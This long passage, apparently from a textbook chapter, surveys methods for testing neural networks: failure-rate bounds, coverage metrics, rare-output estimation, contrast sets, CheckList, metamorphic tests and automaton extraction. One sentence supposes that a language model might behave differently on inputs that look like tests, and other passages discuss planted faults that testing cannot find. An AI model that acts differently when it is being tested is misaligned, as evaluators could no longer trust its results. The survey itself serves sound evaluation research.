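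The bound holds only for the distribution that the engineers sampled. Suppose the 20 bits encode a field in a medical record, the bad pattern is the code for "left blank", and the field is blank in 1% of real records. If the network passes 10,000 uniform random tests, the engineers can correctly bound its failure rate on uniform random inputs at 0.03%, but in the hospital it fails 1% of the time. Testing it on 300 real records would probably have exposed the fault. Someone who knows the pattern can make the network fail every time by entering only that pattern.

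### Russian number names

A network can pass millions of tests and still make mistakes soon afterwards. In *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization*, Gorman and Sproat (2016) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, to turn digits into Russian number names. A speech system must do this before it can read "9801" aloud. Russian number names change with grammatical case and gender, so each example consisted of a number up to one million, a case, a gender and the correct number name.

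The team held out 2.2 million of its 22 million examples as a development (validation) set. After a day of training, the network had an error rate of 0% on this set. On a further 240,000 held-out test examples, the error rate was below 0.0001 but not zero. In one error, the network put 9801 in the right case but gave it the wrong value, 9701. The number and details of the errors varied between training runs.

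By the rule of three, 2.2 million tests without an error bound the failure rate at about 1.4 in a million, and at that rate 240,000 more tests should produce a third of an error on average. Gorman and Sproat refer to a "few remaining errors", so one of the rule's conditions probably didn't hold. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the 0% may be rounded, the team may have used the development set to decide when to stop training, or the two sets may have contained different mixes of numbers.

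In a second experiment, a newer kind of network trained on only 9,000 examples correctly read all 1,000 random test numbers, none of which were in its training data. This result only puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, or three misread numbers in every thousand. Gorman and Sproat consider even much rarer errors unacceptable here. A wrong value misleads listeners, who will usually notice a wrong case ending and still understand the number.

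This domain is small enough to enumerate. A million numbers in six cases and four genders (counting the plural as one) make about 24 million inputs. But the right answers came from a grammar linguists had written by hand, and anyone who has a complete and correct grammar has little need for the network. Gorman and Sproat also report that their models revealed several long-standing bugs in such grammars, so a mismatch found by enumeration might be an error in the grammar rather than in the network.

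### Failure rates of one in a billion

Aviation engineers faced this problem with ordinary software well before neural networks were common. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, where life-critical real-time systems usually had to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Their paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates how long one would have to test a system to check this by experiment.

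A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission corresponds to one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. That failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years to appear with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. For a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second, the same probability means a failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure.

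Testing takes less time on a fast computer. Butler and Finelli calculate that it would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month but can be run ten times a second in testing. At a billion evaluations a second, even the flight controller's 10¹⁵ tests would take less than two weeks. But the testers would still need 10¹⁵ independent inputs that resemble real flights, and a way to tell whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

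They also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 by the sixth bug. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

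The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². But it is hard to show that the failures are independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks can share mistakes too. The 100 copies of BERT all failed on the same kind of passive sentence, so using their majority output would not have helped.

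Testing a reliable system for a long time without seeing a joint failure also doesn't establish that its versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur around once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually occurred once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would probably show none. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a much weaker requirement or give up on confirming the strict one by experiment.

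### Neuron coverage

Engineers who can't run enough tests might choose ones that exercise more of the network. Programmers similarly measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during a set of tests, because a fault in a line that never runs can't show up. Code coverage isn't much use for a network, where almost any input runs the same few lines of code with different numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed instead counting the neurons that the tests activate.

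Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output, scaled within each layer to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input. If a network has six neurons and the tests push four of them above 0 but only one above 0.75, coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75. *DeepXplore* found that MNIST's 10,000 test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that the standard test left part of each network unexercised.

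The assumption is that faults are associated with neurons the tests haven't activated. This could be true of the network with the 20-bit fault. If one neuron responded only to the bad pattern, it would stay inactive through 10,000 tests, and the engineers would know which neuron to investigate. But the network could instead have 20 neurons that each respond to one of the bits, and an output that changes only when all 20 are active together. A dozen random inputs would very probably activate each of the 20 at least once without revealing the fault.

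In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption on eight networks that read digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They took two standard attack algorithms, which search for a small change to an image that makes a network give a wrong answer, and added a term that rewards more even activity among the neurons. They used these to produce 2,095 sets of test images with different levels of coverage.

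They then compared coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation and 33 showed a negative one. Images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose (44 negative correlations out of 64). The team stresses that these are correlations and claims only that coverage is a poor target when generating tests, not that it is useless. Their "defects" were all wrong answers caused by small changes to an image, so the results are weaker evidence about other faults.

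Several other papers reach similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier methods that seemed to find faults through high coverage probably found them because they were searching for adversarial inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) summarises work by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on the inputs that a coverage-driven method produced. Coverage rose without a matching improvement in the networks, and a plain gradient-based attack was more effective. Researchers have since proposed more elaborate criteria. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of activations.

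### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Other researchers try to estimate how often a failure happens without having to observe it first. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a version of this problem in which they could check their estimates. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. These models read a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and score each of 48,262 possible next tokens. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability that a particular token gets the highest score when the input comes from a given distribution, such as random English words.

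Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to measure the true probabilities of output tokens, and picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that many runs, plain sampling would almost always produce no instance of the target token, and the rule of three would then give the same upper bound, about 1 in 22,000, for every target.

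Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each occurrence of that output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. In the 20-bit example, engineers who knew the bad pattern could set each bit to its bad value with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The pattern would then appear in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the samples, and each appearance would count as (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 0.0000078. Multiplying the two gives about one in a million, the original probability, but a few hundred samples are now enough to see the pattern.

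Normally nobody knows the pattern, so the methods find a good distribution using gradients, which estimate how much swapping one token for another would raise the target's score. One method adjusts the probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and can find combinations of tokens that matter together. Both depend on the search reaching inputs that produce the rare output, and give an estimate of zero if it reaches none.

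Two other methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't need an example of the rare output. The better of them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the activations just before the final scores, and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to detect events with a probability of 10⁻⁹. It assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The simpler method assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve.

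To measure accuracy, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. On average, both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The bell-curve method came last and was barely better than giving the same estimate for every target. The method that treats positions separately did best on smaller models and the random walk did best on larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. These rankings are based on adjusted estimates. The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

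Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. They found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets, and that Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to give estimates that are too high. Their own method is based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

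- Start with a population of activations and score each by how close it comes to producing the target.
- Set a threshold that some of them pass, discard the rest and copy the survivors.
- Change the copies slightly, keeping them above the threshold, and repeat with a higher threshold until they produce the target.
- Multiply together the shares that survived at each stage.

If a tenth survive each stage, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. This method assumes that a fitted distribution describes the model's real activations, including the unusual ones. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better than the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because its errors are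 mostly overestimates, a bias that someone checking for a catastrophic failure might prefer.

All these experiments concern small models and single output tokens, but the harmful behaviour that people worry about usually takes many tokens or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton also sample each input token independently, whereas tokens in real text depend on one another.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the worst cases in an evaluation set using extreme-value distributions, which statisticians also use to predict floods. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of 10 million queries will have a one-in-ten chance.

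This extrapolation depends on the evaluation set being large enough to show the trend and on later queries coming from the same distribution. The paper acknowledges that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. It also argues that searching directly for failures has its own errors, because a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice or miss real ones by covering the wrong inputs. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation applies here too, since a trend that fits common failures may not hold for rare ones. The network with the 20-bit fault gives no warning, because it answers correctly on every input unless all 20 bits match.

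Wu and Hilton describe a case in which the probability of an output is easy to estimate even though nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces it. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. If a model computed SHA-256, importance sampling would fail to estimate the probability of a chosen output, but treating the output as random immediately gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

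Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some faulty networks can't be distinguished from sound ones by any efficient test that only chooses inputs and reads outputs. Most networks are easier to search than these. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a network with 100% test accuracy. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds, while a search guided by the network's internal states found several within seconds.

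## What do inputs chosen to test a particular rule show?

Random test strings are an inefficient way to catch a bracket network that only counts. In the earlier example, only 1 test string in 200 exposed it. Someone who already suspects the counting rule can write the failing strings directly:

- State a behaviour that the intended function must have. Here, it must reject every string in which a closing bracket has no earlier partner.
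- Think of a rival rule that lacks this behaviour, and build inputs on which the two rules give different answers. The pair ")(" repeated twenty times has equal numbers of each bracket, so the counting rule accepts it.
- Run the network on those inputs and compare its answers with the right ones.

A network that follows the counting rule exactly gets all such strings wrong, so a few of them are enough to detect it. Twenty right answers would rule out the counting rule and make guessing unlikely, since a network that guessed would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. HANS used the same steps to identify language networks that relied on shared words.

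D'Amour and colleagues call the statement in the first step a contract, and a stress test can show that a network violates it. Measuring ordinary test error checks only the contract about average performance on the test distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test.

A stratified evaluation splits the ordinary test set by some feature and compares the results. For a network that classifies skin conditions, the feature might be skin type. Suppose 5% of the test photographs show dark skin, and the network gets 40% of those wrong and 8% of the others. Its overall error is 9.6%, which doesn't show the difference between the groups. The margin of error is wider for the smaller group, since 5% of 10,000 photographs is only 500.

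A shifted evaluation takes its inputs from a different distribution than the training data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genetic data of mostly British volunteers. Many genetic variants occur together so often that one can stand in for another, and each predictor used a different selection of variants. The predictors had similar errors on other British volunteers, but their errors varied much more on non-British volunteers. The rank correlation between their errors on the two groups was only 0.135.

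Contrastive evaluations change individual inputs and compare the outputs within each matched set, as in the earlier test that swapped "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations. They can reveal that the outputs depend on what was changed, even when average accuracy stays the same. For example, accuracy would not change if swapping the pronoun made ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

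### Contrast sets

Language datasets often have gaps that let crude rules succeed. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the answer is "implies", in either the training set or the test set. A network can therefore treat "cat" as evidence against "implies" and lose almost no accuracy. Collecting more pairs in the same way would reproduce the gap.

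Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed filling in small areas around existing test examples. If d measures how different two inputs are, a contrast set for the example x is a sample, with right answers, of the inputs x′ for which d(x, x′) < ε. In practice experts judge what counts as a small difference. They build the sets as follows:

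- List the abilities that the dataset is supposed to test.
- Pick examples from the existing test set.
- Edit each one by hand, as little as possible, in a way that involves one of those abilities and usually changes the right answer.
- Count the network as consistent on a set only if it gets the original and every edited version right.

In one dataset, the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. Changing "two" dogs to "three" makes a true sentence false but leaves the photographs and almost all the words as they were, so a rule that relies on the unchanged parts gives the old answer. To make an adversarial example, an attacker instead looks for a change that alters the network's answer but not the correct one. Gardner and colleagues also advise people editing test examples not to look at any network's answers as they work, because the edits would then reflect that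 network's quirks.

They made contrast sets for ten datasets and ran a network at or near the best available on each. Four of the results were:

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
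| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

(The scores without a percentage sign give partial credit.) To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, with different people editing and answering the examples. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, less than the networks' scores fell on the same datasets.

Low consistency needs careful interpretation, because one mistake makes a whole set count as wrong. The sets about photographs contain three examples on average, including the original. A network with those two accuracies and unrelated errors would get about 27% of the sets entirely right, so the measured consistency of 30.1% adds little to the accuracies.

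The last row is more informative. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". If the parser's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs. It got both right in 17.3%, not far above the minimum of roughly 11% that its scores on the two versions allow. Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the parser basing its answer on "demanded talks with" and seldom changing it when the rest of the phrase changes. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard collection of parsed English.

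Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand examples. The parsing examples took 15 minutes each.

### CheckList

Contrast sets start from what a dataset's creators know about it. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, wanted a method that would work on any language task, and borrowed from software engineers, who often test a program's behaviour without reading its code. Their CheckList is a grid. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test:

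- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" can produce hundreds of them from short lists of words.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer one way, or at least not the other. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make it more positive.

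Ribeiro and colleagues applied the grid to services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in November 2019 for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They also tested BERT and its successor RoBERTa, two research networks trained for the same task on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of cases that each system failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
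| "The food is not poor" isn't negative | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" isn't negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Changing a place name changes nothing | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Adding a random link or user name changes nothing | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Adding an insult doesn't raise the score | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

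BERT was right on 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained negation, which on its own would suggest that it handled negation well. But many of those sentences probably contain other clues to the reviewer's opinion. The template removes these clues, and BERT fails 84.8% of the time when the negation comes at the end.

A high failure rate shows that the system mishandles a construction, which is often what an engineer needs to know to fix the problem. The rate doesn't estimate how often a customer would see a failure, because it depends on the templates and word lists that the testers chose, and 500 sentences from one template are much less varied than 500 sentences from real messages.

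The method also found faults that experienced teams had missed. Microsoft's team already had its own tests for negation and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. In about five hours, the team thought of some 30 new tests, implemented about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience of language software spent two hours testing BERT on another task. Those who had both the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs each, those who had only the list found 5.5, and those who had neither found 2.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from prompting people to think of more things that could go wrong.

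### Metamorphic testing

Of the three types of test in CheckList, only the minimum functionality test needs someone to supply the right answers. The other two compare the network's outputs with one another. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted them from metamorphic testing, a method for testing software when the right answers are unknown or hard to work out. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should.

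Suppose a network adds lists of numbers, and nobody has worked out the totals. It receives 4,817, 296 and 1,350 and returns 6,463. When the tester enters the same numbers in another order, the network returns 6,453. Reordering the terms can't change a sum, so at least one answer is wrong, but the tester can't tell which from the comparison alone.

If the two answers agree, they may both be wrong. A network that always returned the largest number in the list instead of the total would pass every reordering test. It would also pass a test of whether doubling every term doubles the output. The tester can expose the error by adding 1 to the smallest term, which should raise the total by 1 but usually leaves the largest number unchanged.

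For whole numbers from zero upwards, this last relation defines addition once we know that a list of zeros sums to 0. Any other list can be reached from the zeros by adding 1 to one term at a time, so a network that got the zeros right and raised its output by exactly 1 at every step would be right on every list. But there are 10⁴⁰ lists of ten numbers with up to four digits each, and even more steps between them. Testers can try only a sample of these steps, and the limits on sampling apply to pairs of inputs as they do to single inputs.

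A broken relation also sets a minimum for the error rate. CheckList's second task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, so their order shouldn't matter. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the questions, BERT changed its answer in 4.4% of cases. One of the two answers in each of those cases was wrong, which shows, without using any labels, that at least 2.2% of all the answers were wrong. This bound is weak, since BERT's measured error on the task was 8.9%. Metamorphic tests miss any mistake that the network makes in the same way on both inputs.

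### Tests built around a known rule

With artificial data, researchers can write the rule and choose which cases to leave out of training. In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) arranged four images of handwritten digits in a square. The top left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other three is the answer. The answer is the top right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right if it is 7 to 9.

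Two standard image networks learned this task and scored 100% on ordinary test squares. The team then trained them again without certain combinations. For example, 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right, though they did appear elsewhere. The networks still reached 100% on the training squares, but on test squares made only of the missing combinations, they did worse than random guessing.

Guessing among ten digits gives 10% accuracy, so lower accuracy means something pushed the networks away from the right answer. In the reduced training set, a pointer of 0 never went with the answer 1, 2 or 3, and the networks learned to give those answers very low scores whenever the pointer was 0. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training data did contain this pattern. The pointer rule and the pattern fitted the training squares equally well, and the networks' inductive biases favoured a function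 that used the pattern.

The result depended on what the team left out. In a harder version, a pointer selects a window of several consecutive digits, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. Zhang and colleagues removed from training every case in which a three-digit window held 0, 1 and 2 in any order, and tested only on those cases. Excluding runs in which training failed, the networks got 100% of them right. Other windows, such as 1, 1 and 1, also sum to 3, so this time nothing in the training data taught the networks to avoid the right answer. The networks could not have relied on a stored table of windows, because it would have had no entry for the missing ones.

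*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that write programs. The agents' weights stay fixed, and they record what they learn in notes that they revise after each attempt. The benchmark, CLR-Bench, therefore tests the programs the agents write from those notes rather than the function the network itself computes.

In one task, the agent must count flights for a travel department but leave out those in "review queue B8". The task gives Lufthansa as an example of B8. After a failed attempt, the agent learns that Thai Airways also belongs to B8 and that ITA Airways doesn't. The hidden rule, one of 80 of this kind, is that B8 stands for the founding members of Star Alliance, so the program should also leave out United Airlines, which never appeared in the feedback.

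To find out what rule a program contains, Qiu and colleagues add one new value at a time to an input that otherwise contains only the given examples. If the program still counts a member airline that it should leave out, its rule is too narrow. If it drops an airline that isn't a member, its rule is too broad. With the language model GPT-6-Luna, an agent using a note-taking method called ACE left out the member revealed in practice 92.5% of the time but unseen members only 12.2%, and it correctly kept about 92% of non-members. The agent had written a list of exceptions, which was enough to pass 95% of the practice levels, but it was right on only 8% of the test inputs that contained unseen members and non-members. With another method, ReasoningBank, the rule was too broad, and only 51% of non-members were kept.

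A list may be a sensible conclusion from two members and one non-member. ACE's overall test score rose from 52.5% to 71.5% when Qiu and colleagues told the agent that each label stands for a well-known grouping, so part of the failure came from not knowing how the puzzle worked. But caution about generalizing from so few examples doesn't explain all of it. In another version, later practice attempts included a further member, so the agent's list failed again. ACE added that member to the list but still left out the last unseen one only 9.5% of the time.

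A stronger model, GPT-6-Sol, made the inference much more often. With ACE, it left out about 68% of unseen members and got about 60% of those test inputs right.

### Comparing a model's stated rule with its answer

Language models can also state a rule in words. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules that models stated with their answers on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

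The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as images or as text that used a number for each colour, and had to give a finished grid and a rule. People had done the same task with images for an earlier study. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

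In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stands for the colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, although the colour numbers are arbitrary. It gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude proposed taking the second smallest of the rarest numbers and got the right answer.

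With text and access to programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% for people. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its right grids, as did Gemini for about 27%, Claude for about 19% and people for about 7% of theirs. With images, the models produced the right grid much less often than they stated the intended rule. For example, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles and produced the right grid for 29.2%. Accuracy alone would therefore overstate how well o3 found the rules with text and understate it with images.

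The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from these figures. For about 19% of people's right answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the data don't rule it out. People also saw images, while the models with the high scores saw numbers, and nobody has checked whether people given numbers would use similar shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that high scores on the text version demonstrate humanlike abstraction, and the models' rules are evidence against that claim whatever people given numbers would do.

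The stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the grid. In a sample the team checked, the rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases. But when the grid is right, both the intended rule and an unintended one may match it, so this check can't show which one the model used. New grids on which the two rules give different answers would be a better test. The rules also varied between runs. When the team ran a subset of puzzles three times, only about 55% received the same classification each time.

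In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested 2026 models, newer than any Beger and colleagues tested, on 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 ideas. They didn't ask the models to state their rules, but each puzzle has ten test grids instead of the original three, so an unintended rule is less likely to get every grid right. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of all grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

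Some of those failures may be mistakes in applying the right rule. A solver who knows the rule but gets one grid in ten wrong would solve all ten only 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues found better evidence of wrong rules in a small network they trained from scratch. It solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles with three examples of each puzzle and in 58.3% with 24, as one would expect if several rules fit the three examples.

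More broadly, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that models can answer the key questions about a concept correctly without understanding it, and that this failure is common enough to put widely trusted benchmarks in doubt. An examiner can infer from a few answers that a student understands a concept because, for example, a person who can explain what a balanced string of brackets is can usually recognise one. That inference fails for a model that can give the definition but then accepts ")(" as balanced.

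A wrong application refutes the claim that the model computes the intended function. It is harder to tell whether it also shows a lack of understanding, because stating a rule and applying it are different tasks. With images, o3 often stated the intended rule but still produced the wrong grid. Beger and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model partly grasped the idea, even though accuracy does not reflect it. The same kind of mismatch can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one measures understanding by the definition or the application.

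### What a pass rules out

A single failure on a well-made test shows that the network does not compute the intended function, but it seldom identifies the function the network does compute. For example, a network trained to recognize balanced brackets may accept ")(" repeated twenty times because it checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, or because it accepts every string of even length.

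Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because nobody can label every input near an example, and that other test sets have the same limitation. Suppose the bracket network rejects every string that begins with a closing bracket. It is then not using the counting rule, but it could be using a slightly better one, which accepts a string if it has equal numbers of each bracket, begins with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one. That rule wrongly accepts "())(()" and about 28.8 billion strings of 40 brackets. A tester who thought only of the counting rule would have had no reason to try these strings.

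Passing is even weaker evidence that a network has learned the rule if engineers have trained it on similar inputs. The networks that improved on HANS after such training may have learned only its templates. Gardner and colleagues keep contrast sets out of training because the edited examples also have patterns that a network could exploit.

The results of all these tests also carry over to real use only if the network treats a test input as it would treat the same request in use. A language model might respond differently to an input that shows signs of being a test, such as an unusually tidy scenario. Its passes would then be evidence only about inputs that look like tests. Making small edits to real messages, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with messages to airlines, leaves fewer such signs than writing sentences from templates.

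## Can the learned function be extracted as a finite automaton and checked?

A tester who writes inputs to expose a wrong rule has to think of that rule first. The tester can instead use the network's outputs to build a simpler machine that behaves the same way, and read the rule from that machine. For networks that take sequences as input and output yes or no, researchers usually build a finite automaton.

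A finite automaton has a fixed, finite set of states. It starts in one of them and reads a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it to a state that depends only on that symbol and the current state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of these after reading the last symbol. A language is any set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

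For example, one regular language consists of the pair "()" repeated any number of times, including zero. Three states are enough for it:

| State | Next state after "(" | Next state after ")" | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (start) | Open | Failed | Yes |
| Open | Failed | Closed | No |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | No |

These are the balanced strings in which brackets never nest. To allow nesting up to depth n, an automaton needs n + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to n and one for failure. The balanced strings of all lengths don't form a regular language, because the depth can grow without limit and each depth needs its own state. But 22 states are enough to classify all 1.1 trillion strings of 40 brackets correctly, because a string that goes deeper than 20 has too few brackets left to close.

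Engineers can check whether two automata agree on every string, of any length, by listing every pair of states that the two can occupy after reading the same string. The automata agree if no pair has exactly one accepting state. Two automata with 22 states each have at most 484 such pairs, so if an engineer knew that a network agreed with a 22-state automaton, a few hundred checks could replace 1.1 trillion tests. It is hard to find that automaton and show that the network agrees with it.

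### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an unknown regular language from a teacher, meaning anything that can answer two types of query:

- Membership query: is this string in the language?
- Equivalence query: does this automaton accept exactly the strings in the language? If not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string on which the two differ.

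The algorithm records the answers in an observation table. Each row is labeled with a string and each column with a possible continuation, and each cell records whether the language contains the string followed by the continuation. If two strings have identical rows, the algorithm treats them as leading to the same state. This works because two strings need separate states only if adding the same continuation to both can give one string in the language and one outside it. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) restates, a language is regular exactly when grouping together the strings that don't need separate states gives finitely many groups.

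Suppose the teacher knows the "()" language above. The table starts with the empty string as its only row and column. Membership queries show that the language contains the empty string but not "(" or ")". No existing row has the answer "no", so the algorithm adds "(" as a second state. It then tries adding one more symbol to "(" and finds that "((" is not in the language and "()" is. Every one-symbol extension now matches one of the two states, so the table is complete enough to define an automaton.

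This first automaton has an accepting state and a rejecting state. Either bracket leads from the first to the second, and a closing bracket leads back. It therefore accepts "))", and the teacher returns that string as a counterexample. The automaton had treated "(" and ")" as equivalent because the language contains neither. Adding a closing bracket to each separates them, since "()" is in the language and "))" isn't. The algorithm adds this continuation as a column:

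| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by ")" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No |
| ( | No | Yes |
| ) | No | No |

The three rows now differ and correspond to the states Closed, Open and Failed. The algorithm makes a few more membership queries to fill in the transitions, then proposes the correct automaton, which the teacher accepts. The whole process takes two equivalence queries and membership queries on 11 different strings.

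Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*). With both types of query, the time L* needs grows only polynomially with the number of states.

### Using a trained network as the teacher

Weiss and colleagues used trained recurrent networks as the teacher. A recurrent network stores information about the symbols it has processed in a list of numbers, its state vector, which it updates after each symbol. A classifier turns the final vector into a yes or no. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. But nobody can compare a network with an automaton on every string, and random strings may take a long time to reveal a difference.

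The team therefore approximated the equivalence query by dividing the network's possible state vectors into blocks and treating each block as a state of a second, rougher automaton. The check works as follows:

- Put all the state vectors in one block.
- Starting with the shortest strings, follow both the network and the proposed automaton, and record which automaton state goes with each block.
- If the network and the automaton give different answers on a string, return it as a counterexample.
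- If one block goes with two different automaton states, find a continuation that separates those states and run the network on it. Either this produces a counterexample or the block is too coarse, in which case split it and start again.
- If no conflict remains, accept the automaton.

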